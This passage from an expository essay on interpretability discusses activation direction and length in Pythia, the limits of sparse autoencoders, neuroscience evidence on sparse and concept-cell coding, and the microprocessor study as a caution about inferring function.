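| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |

Vardhan and Teja conclude that an activation's direction and length have partly different roles, with direction mainly guiding attention and length affecting how the model processes grammar.

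Scaling has an effect because each attention or perceptron block in Pythia receives a normalised copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the unnormalised vector. LayerNorm subtracts the average entry from a vector and divides the result by its standard deviation, so multiplying the vector by 0.75 or 1.25 makes practically no difference to what the block receives. But it does change how far the block's output turns the vector. Suppose the vector is (20, 0) and the block adds (0, 5). The sum is 14 degrees away from the original direction. If we first shorten the vector to (15, 0), the block still adds (0, 5), but the sum is 18 degrees away. If we lengthen it to (25, 0), the sum is 11 degrees away.

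Length therefore determines how much each new contribution can turn the vector. A change in length at one layer becomes a change in direction at the next, so the experiment separates the two only at the layer where the change is made. The rotated and scaled vectors also stop being equally far from their normal values as they pass through the network. With a displacement of 5 at each layer, rotated vectors were 35.9 away by layer 15, and scaled ones were 12.7 away. This difference results partly from how the network processes direction, but it means the 42.9-fold ratio doesn't compare equal disturbances throughout the network.

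Rescaling is also probably a more natural change than random rotation. Vectors in these layers usually have lengths between 15 and 25, so scaling a vector of length 20 by 0.75 or 1.25 keeps its length within the normal range. A random rotation in 1,024 dimensions will probably give a vector the model rarely or never produces. Rotations towards other meaningful directions might do more or less damage. Vardhan and Teja repeated the experiment with five random seeds, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of random rotations, but it may not hold for other kinds of rotation.

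The grammar result is harder to explain away, because scaling did more damage there despite moving the vectors less by the end. But the contrast between the two tests is weaker evidence of separate roles than it looks, because the grammar test ignores any damage that affects the correct and incorrect sentences equally. A rise in loss of 3.76 means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell from about 1 in 61 to 1 in 2,600, yet its grammar accuracy fell only from 89.5 to 87.9 per cent. If a rotation lowers the probability of "run" from 0.02 to 0.0004 and that of "runs" from 0.005 to 0.0001, the loss on "run" rises by 3.9, but the correct verb remains more probable. A fairer comparison would measure both the loss and the relative probability of the alternatives on the same sentences.

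Damaging a vector's length also doesn't show that length carries information about grammar, because the length could be necessary without representing anything, like deCharms and Zador's pacemaker neuron. Vardhan and Teja tested for this information by using probes to identify each word's part of speech. A probe given only the length was right 29.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance. A probe given only the direction was right 81.6 per cent of the time, and one given the whole vector was right 82.3 per cent, so length added very little to direction.

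Length correlated with a word's depth in the grammatical structure of its sentence, but only at 0.14. Scaling reduced this correlation by 75 per cent, and Vardhan and Teja take this reduction as an explanation for the grammar errors. But randomly changing the lengths would weaken almost any correlation with length, whether or not the model used it.

They also tried repairing parts of the disturbed model with outputs saved from a normal run. Restoring the attention outputs recovered 28.4 per cent of the loss caused by rotation and 15.2 per cent of the loss caused by scaling. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs recovered 13.7 per cent of the loss from rotation and 29.9 per cent of the loss from scaling. These results support the idea that rotation and scaling do their damage through partly different routes, but even the more effective repair for each leaves about 70 per cent of the loss unexplained.

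Other models didn't all show the same pattern. In a larger Pythia model, rotation did even more damage relative to scaling. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, rotation again raised the loss much more than scaling, but repairing attention helped more after scaling than after rotation. In TinyLlama-1.1B, scaling raised the loss about five times as much as rotation at small displacements. TinyLlama uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries without first subtracting their average, and Vardhan and Teja suggest this explains the reversal. But RMSNorm removes length just as LayerNorm does, and the models differ in other ways. If TinyLlama's vectors are shorter, for example, the same displacement is a larger relative change. A displacement of 2 can shorten a vector of length 20 by a tenth, but a vector of length 3 by two-thirds. To test the explanation, researchers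 would need to train models that differ only in their normalisation and choose displacements in proportion to each vector's length.

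## Does a sparse description recover the units a system uses?

Researchers who call a representation sparse may mean that few neurons fire at any moment, that a few entries from a large dictionary are enough to rebuild each response, or that the dictionary's entries are the units the system uses. The second can be true without the first. Nearly every entry of a language model's residual stream is non-zero, yet a sparse autoencoder can approximate the whole vector with a few dozen features. And when two different dictionaries fit equally well, we can't tell from the fit which of them, if either, contains the network's own units.

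### A sparse model of natural images

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the best-known sparse model in neuroscience. They trained it to rebuild small patches of natural-scene photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. Training minimised the squared error plus a penalty for using many patterns at once. The model learned small, tilted, edge-like patterns. These resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which are the arrangements of light and dark that make the cells fire. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders directly to this line of work.

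Olshausen and Field fitted their model to photographs, not to recordings from neurons. Its resemblance to simple cells suggests that these cells suit the statistics of natural scenes, and it is impressive that so few assumptions produced it. But the resemblance doesn't establish that sparseness is the explanation, since Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained similar patterns in 1997 by making a model's outputs as statistically independent as possible. It also doesn't show how many cells fire when an animal looks at a scene. Olshausen and Field left open whether the primary visual cortex uses sparse coding, and they put that question in the title of their longer 1997 paper.

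### Concept cells and grandmother cells

Direct evidence of selective firing came from the human medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One unit responded to several photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to about 80 other pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. Of almost a thousand units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and about two in five of those responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

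These "concept cells" revived an old argument about grandmother cells, hypothetical neurons that each stand for one person or thing. Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the label, arguing that if only a handful of cells represented Aniston, an electrode that samples a few dozen cells would almost never find one. The Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. In 2006 Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated that each cell responds to roughly half a per cent of the things a person can recognise, or 50 to 150 things for someone who recognises 10,000 to 30,000.

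Jeffrey Bowers replied in 2009 that theories of grandmother cells had never required a single cell per person, and could allow many copies of each cell and weak responses to related things. David Plaut and James McClelland objected that the recordings fit a distributed code, in which no cell identifies a person by itself. The dispute is partly about the definition of a grandmother cell and partly about whether later stages of the brain use one cell's firing as a signal on its own, which can't be determined from recordings alone. The patient H.M., who lost much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides in surgery, could still recognise people who had been famous before the operation, though he formed almost no new memories. This suggests that concept cells are more plausible as units of memory than as units of recognition.

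### How the recording affects measured sparseness

Experimenters can show a patient only a small number of pictures, which makes cells look more selective than they are. Suppose a cell responds to 100 of 20,000 recognisable things and the experimenter shows 90 of them at random. The cell has a 64 per cent chance of responding to none of the pictures and a 29 per cent chance of responding to exactly one. So about four in five of the cells like this that respond to any picture respond to only one, and look like grandmother cells.

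Electrodes have the opposite bias and make a population look more active than it is. They detect a cell only when it fires, so cells that stay silent throughout the recording are missing from the sample.

The animal's state also matters. Theories of efficient coding predict that the retina should send few spikes, each carrying a lot of information, and recordings from isolated retinas seemed to support this. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* compared these recordings with ones from awake and anaesthetised mice, made in the optic tract, which carries optic nerve fibres towards the brain's visual centres. The stimulus in every condition was a randomly flickering light.

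| Condition | Spikes per second (mean) | Bits per second (median) | Bits per spike (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 34.9 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| Gas anaesthetic | 13.0 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Injected anaesthetic | 10.9 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Isolated retina | 6.9 | 6.2 | 2.3 |

Cells in awake mice fired five times as often as cells in isolated retinas but conveyed only slightly more information. Brightness probably doesn't explain the difference, because about ten times as much light reached the isolated retinas, and more light usually makes these cells fire more. The denser activity was also easier to decode. In about a third of the awake recordings, a linear decoder needed fewer than ten cells to produce an estimate that correlated with the actual flicker at 0.6. With isolated retinas, it needed at least 30 or so to reach the same correlation.

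ON cells normally fire more when the light gets brighter. In awake mice, however, 36 of 84 ON cells barely responded to brightening but fired less when the light dimmed, dropping from a baseline of about 62 spikes a second. Only 3 of 428 cells did this under anaesthesia. A researcher who counted a cell as active only when its firing rose would miss this signal.

The flicker filled the whole visual field, so the study measured how much each cell fires, not what fraction of cells respond to a natural scene. A sparse model might also fit the dense activity well. But isolated retinas are a poor guide to how sparse retinal activity is in a living animal.

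### Why an autoencoder can choose the wrong parts

A sparse autoencoder can fit activations perfectly with units the network doesn't use. Suppose a network represents two features along d₁ and d₂, directions of length one at right angles, and both are present with strength 1. The activation vector is

x = d₁ + d₂

The usual sparsity penalty, L1, sums the absolute values of the coefficients, so describing x = d₁ + d₂ with both features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A merged unit along (d₁ + d₂)/√2 also has length one, and it rebuilds x exactly with a coefficient of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the merged unit, even though we built x from two features.

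The merged unit can't rebuild d₁ alone, so a small dictionary may still do better with separate units. A larger dictionary can include both merged and separate units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries needs two active features for each coloured shape. A dictionary with nine entries can have a separate feature for each combination, such as "blue square", so it needs only one active feature. Training then favours the nine compound units over the six that the network uses.

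Some autoencoders limit the number of active features instead of penalising their sum, but the wrong limit causes a similar error. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) analyses an autoencoder that can activate only one of its two units at a time, with two features at right angles that sometimes occur together. Suppose 80 per cent of inputs contain one feature and 20 per cent contain both. If each unit points along its own feature, the autoencoder reconstructs single features perfectly but misses half of every pair. Tilting each unit towards the other by an angle φ raises the squared error on single features from 0 to sin² φ and lowers it on pairs from 1 to 1 − sin 2φ. The average error is smallest when tan 2φ = 2 × 0.2/0.8, which gives a tilt of about 13 degrees. Neither unit then matches its feature, even though the dictionary has the same number of entries as there are features.

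Two common results of these pressures are feature splitting and feature absorption. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three. In feature absorption, a narrow feature includes part of a broad one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives an example in which the unit for "short" includes the direction for "starts with S", so the unit for "starts with S" stays off for that word. The reconstruction is still perfect with one fewer active feature, but the unit for "starts with S" now has an exception that isn't in its label. In a test with four known features, an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but not when one of them occurred only alongside another.

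Leask and colleagues looked for signs of both missing and merged features in real dictionaries. They trained eight autoencoders, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For instance, a dictionary of 1,536 entries had a feature for "make sure" that the 768-entry one lacked. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries, which split many of them into parts that people can understand. A feature for Albert Einstein became a combination of features for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and words starting with a capital E, among others.

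The missing features are strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The evidence from Einstein is weaker. The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and like the first, it was trained to find a sparse description. A direction that the network uses as one unit could still lie close to the directions for related concepts, and an autoencoder could then describe it as a mixture of them.

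### Do the same features come back?

If an autoencoder finds the network's own units, training it again should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 45 degrees) in both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that rebuilds it. Even at this threshold, only 42 per cent of features were shared in a small language model, Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had 131,000 features. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight.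 Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a plausible label does not indicate that a feature will appear again with a different seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that rarely recur across training runs matter less. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations and called a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their firing less often. Explanations of the unstable features also mentioned word fragments far more often than explanations of the stable ones.

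The type of autoencoder made a large difference to stability, but the most stable type rebuilt the activations less well:

| Type of autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Fixed number active (TopK) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

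Stability isn't proof that the features are right, since the L1 penalty could produce the same merged units every time.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from one run lie in much the same subspace as those from another. The runs seem to describe that subspace with different axes. To test whether this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed. A feature found in the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing with another seed, although the plane was recoverable.

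In GPT-2, however, the shared region has far more dimensions than a plane. The unstable features have an effective dimension 59 to 65 per cent that of the whole space, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. We can infer little about any particular feature from knowing that two runs share so large a region, so the subspace isn't a convenient replacement unit.

Agreement on the dictionary would still not be enough. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two autoencoders can have exactly the same dictionary and fit the data equally well, but use different features for the same input. Suppose a dictionary for a plane contains a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), m = (1, 1)/√2 and n = (1, −1)/√2, and two features can be active at once. Then

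(3, 1) = 3a + 1b = 2√2 m + √2 n

Both descriptions are exact and use two features, but they share none. One autoencoder could detect a and b, and the other could detect m and n.

Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which independent runs should nearly agree on both the dictionary and the coefficients. The reconstruction must be good, the data must cover the possible activations densely, and features must occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together. Directions used together must also be close enough to perpendicular that the reconstructed vector has roughly the same length as the vector of coefficients. In the example, a and m are only 45 degrees apart, so they fail this condition if they can occur together. Two modified autoencoders based on these ideas were more stable than a standard one and had lower reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues treat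 agreement between runs as necessary for finding a network's true features, but not sufficient.

Training on more data makes the features more consistent, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. For the model Gemma 2 2B and one type of autoencoder, the share of closely matched features rose from 2.2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 16.9 per cent with 25 million and 28.9 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million. These shares may be too high, because the runs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs the paper lists, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be extremely unlikely. More data may not remove the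 instability entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest defence of a unique dictionary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds its representations from a fixed set of features, with at most K active at once, and that inputs richly cover every combination of features. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe every input exactly with fewer than K active features, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. The "blue square" dictionary needs one active feature instead of two, but only if blue and square always have the same relative strength. A faint blue on a strong square would need a second feature, so this dictionary doesn't contradict the result.

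This argument is based on the number of active features, but the L1 penalty sums their strengths, so merging features can still lower it. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 2, the penalty is 3 with separate features and √2 + 1, or about 2.41, with a "blue square" feature plus an extra 1 of square. Peng and colleagues therefore require researchers to choose the number of active features appropriately.

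Their theory predicts that a small dictionary will contain the most common features, and that larger dictionaries will keep them and add rarer ones. In two models that turn whole texts into vectors, about 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had matches in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. Some broad features that disappeared through splitting came back in still larger dictionaries, as the theory predicts.

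The 70 per cent doesn't conflict with Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent, because the two figures measure different things. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2 per cent of the largest dictionary, so common features could persist while most of a large dictionary changes with the seed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

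### Random networks and random dictionaries

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an autoencoder trained on it should find no learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting networks. They had a language model write an explanation of each feature and use it to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, especially in larger models, the explanations predicted activity about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

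A likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own consistent vector. An autoencoder can find a unit that responds to one word, which is easy to explain. When Heap and colleagues gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared, the explanations did little better than chance. Trained and random networks also differed in a way the scores did not reflect. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but in random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

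Whether features recur across training seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features' explanations could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared with a different seed. Recurrence is therefore a more demanding test than a good explanation, although passing it doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

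Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, each dictionary direction had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. In others, either the directions or the weights that detect features stayed fixed at their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as normal ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing a chosen fact without affecting others.

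The version whose directions could move a little is not fully random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, so it can gain a learned component with 0.6 of its length. That is substantial in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly at right angles. The comparison still damages the tests, because a score of 0.87 isn't good evidence of well-chosen directions if directions tied to random ones can reach it.

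### Features for reasoning

A sparse description can also go wrong in how its features are labeled. Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by selecting those that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these words alone were enough to activate the features.

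Sparsity might favour words over reasoning. Suppose the activation on a reasoning text has a component of length 1 along a direction for "wait", and another of length 1 that reflects how the argument proceeds. Because arguments vary so much, this second component is spread over 100 directions, with 0.1 on each. An L1 penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every coefficient, and sets it to zero if it would become negative, leaves 0.8 for "wait" and nothing for the other 100 directions. The sparse description therefore loses the entire argument component, which made up half of the activation's squared length.

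Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active. The average increase was 0.52 to 1.47 standard deviations, similar to the difference of 0.68 to 1.04 between real reasoning and ordinary text. A few words can therefore have about as large an effect as real reasoning, but because the two ranges come from separate comparisons, they don't show that each feature reached the same level.

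The researchers had a language model write counterexamples for 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words. It wrote texts that activated a feature but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased real reasoning until the feature stopped activating. None of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

Those criteria are strict. A feature had to not respond to typical reasoning phrases and still respond when reasoning was paraphrased, and a capable language model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions. Many features with useful labels might fail such a test. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by its strongest response to several ways of inserting words, which makes a response to words easier to find. They don't claim that the models lack representations of reasoning, which could be spread over many features or stored non-linearly. Their result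 is strong evidence against assuming that a feature represents reasoning just because it is more active on reasoning text.

### Does a useful dictionary have to be unique?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept most of these findings and reply that a dictionary needn't be unique to be useful. Paulo and Belrose themselves recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A feature that reliably detects a topic in a model's activations remains reliable even if another training run divides the space differently. Results from Ghosh and colleagues support this. With 5 million tokens, their autoencoders were close to the reference at rebuilding activations and at identifying concepts from a single feature, even though few individual features matched.

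This is a good defence of the tool, but anyone who relies on this defence can no longer treat success at a task as evidence that the dictionary contains the network's own units. The defence also doesn't cover every use. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features to check, for example, that it will never lie. Finding no feature for lying would be reassuring only if the dictionary were complete, and autoencoders are most likely to miss rare features.

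## Where does the comparison between brains and artificial networks break down?

Sparse coding came to interpretability from neuroscience, and Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that almost everything else did too. Sharkey, a researcher at Goodfire, was answering colleagues who think mechanistic interpretability doesn't yet have a paradigm, Thomas Kuhn's term for the concepts, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. In Sharkey's view, the field has always had one, taken from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of simple artificial networks as models of the mind.

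The inherited concepts include the ideas that networks represent things, and that representations can be spread over many neurons and added on top of one another. Interpretability researchers also use similar methods. They collect the inputs that activate a unit most, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with visual cells in 1959, and they remove components much as neuroscientists burn or cool parts of a brain. The two fields also share standards for a worthwhile result. A paper about a "Donald Trump neuron" in an artificial network interested people for the same reasons as the Jennifer Aniston cell. Sharkey considers the inheritance unfortunate because computational neuroscience hasn't made much progress in many years of research.

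In the discussion under the post, Adam Shai agreed that progress had been slow but blamed the framework as well as the difficulty of experimenting on brains. Experiments on artificial networks are easy, so Shai took the limited results so far as weak evidence that the approach itself is wrong. A commenter with a background in neuroscience found some of the parallels superficial, because many of the shared ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped, and because experimenters in every science turn parts up or down. Another commenter complained that the field had ignored research on explainable machine learning, which had already discussed many of the same problems.

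Sharkey accepts that the choice of a parent field for interpretability is subjective, and doubts that knowing more neuroscience would have saved interpretability researchers much time. For choosing units, where interpretability came from matters less than whether it is open to the same mistakes as neuroscience, and sharing a very general method is enough to make it so. For example, inferring what a part does from the damage its removal causes can mislead someone studying a brain, a network or a car engine. But researchers can check far more in a network than in a brain, so some of these mistakes are easier to catch in a network.

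### What full access changes

Anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation. In a brain, electrodes miss silent cells, and an unrecorded cell might have explained the result. But researchers can still test the network on only a sample of inputs, and a unit that responds to one text in a million has a 99 per cent chance of staying silent throughout a test of 10,000 texts.

Researchers can also run the same text through a network twice, changing only one activation the second time. Nobody can return a rat's brain to its exact state before a whisker touched a plate, so Zuo and colleagues could not rule out that a good sweep of the whiskers produced both clear spike timing and a correct choice. In a network, an experimenter could keep the equivalent of the sweep fixed and alter only the signal. The weights don't adapt between the two runs, although later layers may compensate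 within a run. But the danger of pushing the network into a state it never reaches by itself is as great as in a brain.

Researchers know an artificial network's weights, so they can work out what each later component reads. If a neuron in the next perceptron has input weights (0.8, 0.6), moving its input vector along (0.6, −0.8) doesn't change its output, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Neuroscientists had to argue about whether later brain areas could read spike latencies at all. A network researcher could find the equivalent of deCharms and Zador's neuron without an axon by looking at the weights. But many components read from the residual stream, and a direction that one ignores may affect another. Even if a neuron reads a direction, nothing later may depend on that neuron.

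Neuroscientists also have to infer from recordings how normalisation works in the brain, where a neuron's response can depend on the total activity around it. In a transformer, the formula is in the code, so researchers can calculate whether information about a vector's length reaches the next block. They still have to account for the way normalisation makes each feature's scaled value depend on the others. Suppose a block divides the vector (3, 4) by its length and receives (0.6, 0.8). If we add 5 to the first entry, the vector becomes (8, 4) and the block receives about (0.89, 0.45). The second entry it receives has nearly halved, although we changed only the first.

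Finally, standard networks have no biological noise. The same text produces the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so researchers don't need to average over repeated trials. But neuroscientists also rely on noise, because it limits which differences between responses could matter. Suppose 100 equally likely texts each produce a slightly different activation vector. The vector identifies the text, so it carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The vector's length alone probably identifies the text too, if we record enough decimal places, and so does its direction.

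The standard test from neuroscience, which drops a property and measures how much information is lost, would therefore suggest that we could discard either property. Interpretability researchers avoid this by restricting the decoder, for instance to a linear probe, but then the result depends on the restriction. Because it is so easy to show that activity encodes something in a system without noise, researchers have to rely more on evidence about how the network reads out that activity.

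### Is there anything like spike timing?

Artificial networks do process things in order, so several of their properties might be analogous to spike timing, including token position. Information about a person might be stored in the vector for the person's name or in that of a later full stop. An experimenter who looks at the wrong position will miss it, just as one who looks at the wrong moment can miss a spike.

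But a spike is brief, and the receiving neuron has to respond as it arrives, whereas an attention head can use information from any earlier token in its range. A token's vector also can't arrive early or late, as the first spike could in the whisker cortex. The input text fixes each word's position, so a transformer can't shift that position to signal what the word means.

Depth is another possible analogue of timing, because the layer at which information first appears is a little like a latency. In OthelloGPT, for example, the legal moves were often available at an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover the whole board. But later layers can't easily use this difference, because the residual stream is a running sum. Whether (1, 0) was added at layer 3 or layer 7, its direct contribution to what layer 10 receives is the same. The difference could reach layer 10 only if the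 layers in between responded to it and changed what they added to the stream.

Recurrent networks come closest to brains, because the same units influence one another from step to step. Sharkey and Shai disagreed about how far this similarity extends. Sharkey had listed a 2013 study by David Sussillo and Omri Barak as early interpretability work that the field overlooked. The study analysed recurrent networks by finding states that barely change from one step to the next. Shai said the method applies only to recurrent systems. Sharkey agreed but said these networks are still fairly deep "if we count time as depth".

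Ten steps of a recurrent network are equivalent to ten layers that all have the same weights. But the layers of a standard transformer have different weights, so the next layer may change a vector that the previous one left unchanged. Counting time as depth therefore doesn't make the method work on both kinds of network.

Language models are also recurrent when they generate text, since each token they produce becomes part of their next input. But they work in discrete steps, while a spike can occur at any time between two others. This is why neuroscientists can ask whether a neural code has a resolution of 2 milliseconds or 20. Nothing between a model's fourth and fifth tokens can carry information in the same way. Language models therefore have a counterpart to the order of spikes, but not to the precision of their timing. Artificial networks built from spiking units, such as the one Taylor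 and colleagues trained on natural films, are an exception.

### The microprocessor study

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers already understood completely. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the older joke that inspired the test, in which biologists get a hundred radios, snip one transistor in each, and note which radios start to buzz.

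Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I; a nearly identical version was used in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to simulate it running video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours. They counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike and applied a range of standard analyses.

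| Method | Finding | What the known design adds |
|---|---|---|
| Damage one transistor at a time | 186 transistors stopped only one of the games | Transistors implement simple functions, and none is specific to a game |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlations | Weak between pairs, strong across many transistors | Much like the brain, although the chip's interactions are very simple |
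| Average activity of each region | Different regions had different rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | Registers influence the accumulator | True, but the accumulator also influences the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six signals | Some matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | True, but little help in explaining how the chip computes |

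None of these methods recovered the organisation that engineering students learn, even with the complete wiring diagram that made the simulation possible. In that organisation, the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The damage test shows how a correct causal result can mislead. Suppose a fault stops an adder from carrying a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. The chip can still add 1 and 2, but not 8 and 8. If only Donkey Kong needs such a carry before its first picture appears, the fault will stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games running. We would then call the faulty part a "Donkey Kong transistor", although it is used for arithmetic.

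Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that Jonas and Kording's article was controversial. They acknowledge the obvious objection that brains differ from processors, since neurons are analogue, work in parallel and have far more inputs than transistors, and they advise scepticism about generalising from one to the other. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has a single type of transistor, far fewer modules and no randomness. They therefore see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on a brain.

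That answer is only partly convincing. A transistor's contribution to a game depends on a program stored outside the processor, and a method that suits specialised parts could fail on such a general-purpose machine. Jonas and Kording say that tuning curves are arguably better justified in the brain because its areas are more modular, although they suspect this may be an illusion. They also simulated only the start of each game, and they think the damage test would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

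The study is strong evidence that familiar-looking results can appear without any understanding of the system, and the tuned transistors are a concrete case of Brette's causal objection. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens in brains. Artificial networks fall between the chip and brains, since they learn as brains do but are as open to inspection as the chip.

### Limits that full access leaves in place

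The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that interpretability researchers will run into the same problems as neuroscientists, because complex systems are hard to understand with their tools. One problem is that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed for a comprehensive understanding of a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Settling for an approximate understanding does not avoid this.

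Removing neurons one by one isn't enough when some neurons can back up others. If any one of three neurons can do a job, removing one or two of them changes nothing, so only removing all three reveals what they do. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 166 million groups of three. Testing groups of every size in a layer of just 300 would take 2³⁰⁰ experiments, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These worst cases show that no method can guarantee success on every network, but a particular network may have enough structure for a good guess to replace most of the search.

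Interventions can also wrongly tie part of a network to a function. The Transmitter describes these errors as localisation illusions. For example, suppose the first entry of a layer's activation vector is 1 for polite text and −1 for rude text, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second entry controls the output, but it is 0 for both kinds of text. The vectors are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and politeness has no effect on the output.

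Now suppose a researcher investigates the direction halfway between the two axes. Giving the polite vector the rude one's projection onto this direction means adding (−1, −1), which changes (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output changes because the second entry has changed, so the direction seems to both encode politeness and control the output. Yet swapping either entry between the two texts would not change the output. A researcher who knows the weights can see that nothing later in the network uses the first entry, but in a large model, checking this requires following every later path.

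Recording more units also produces more false discoveries unless the analysis accounts for the extra tests. If a researcher tests 10,000 unrelated units at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 500 will pass by chance. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had deliberately left out the correction for testing many regions at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

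### Defining units by what they do

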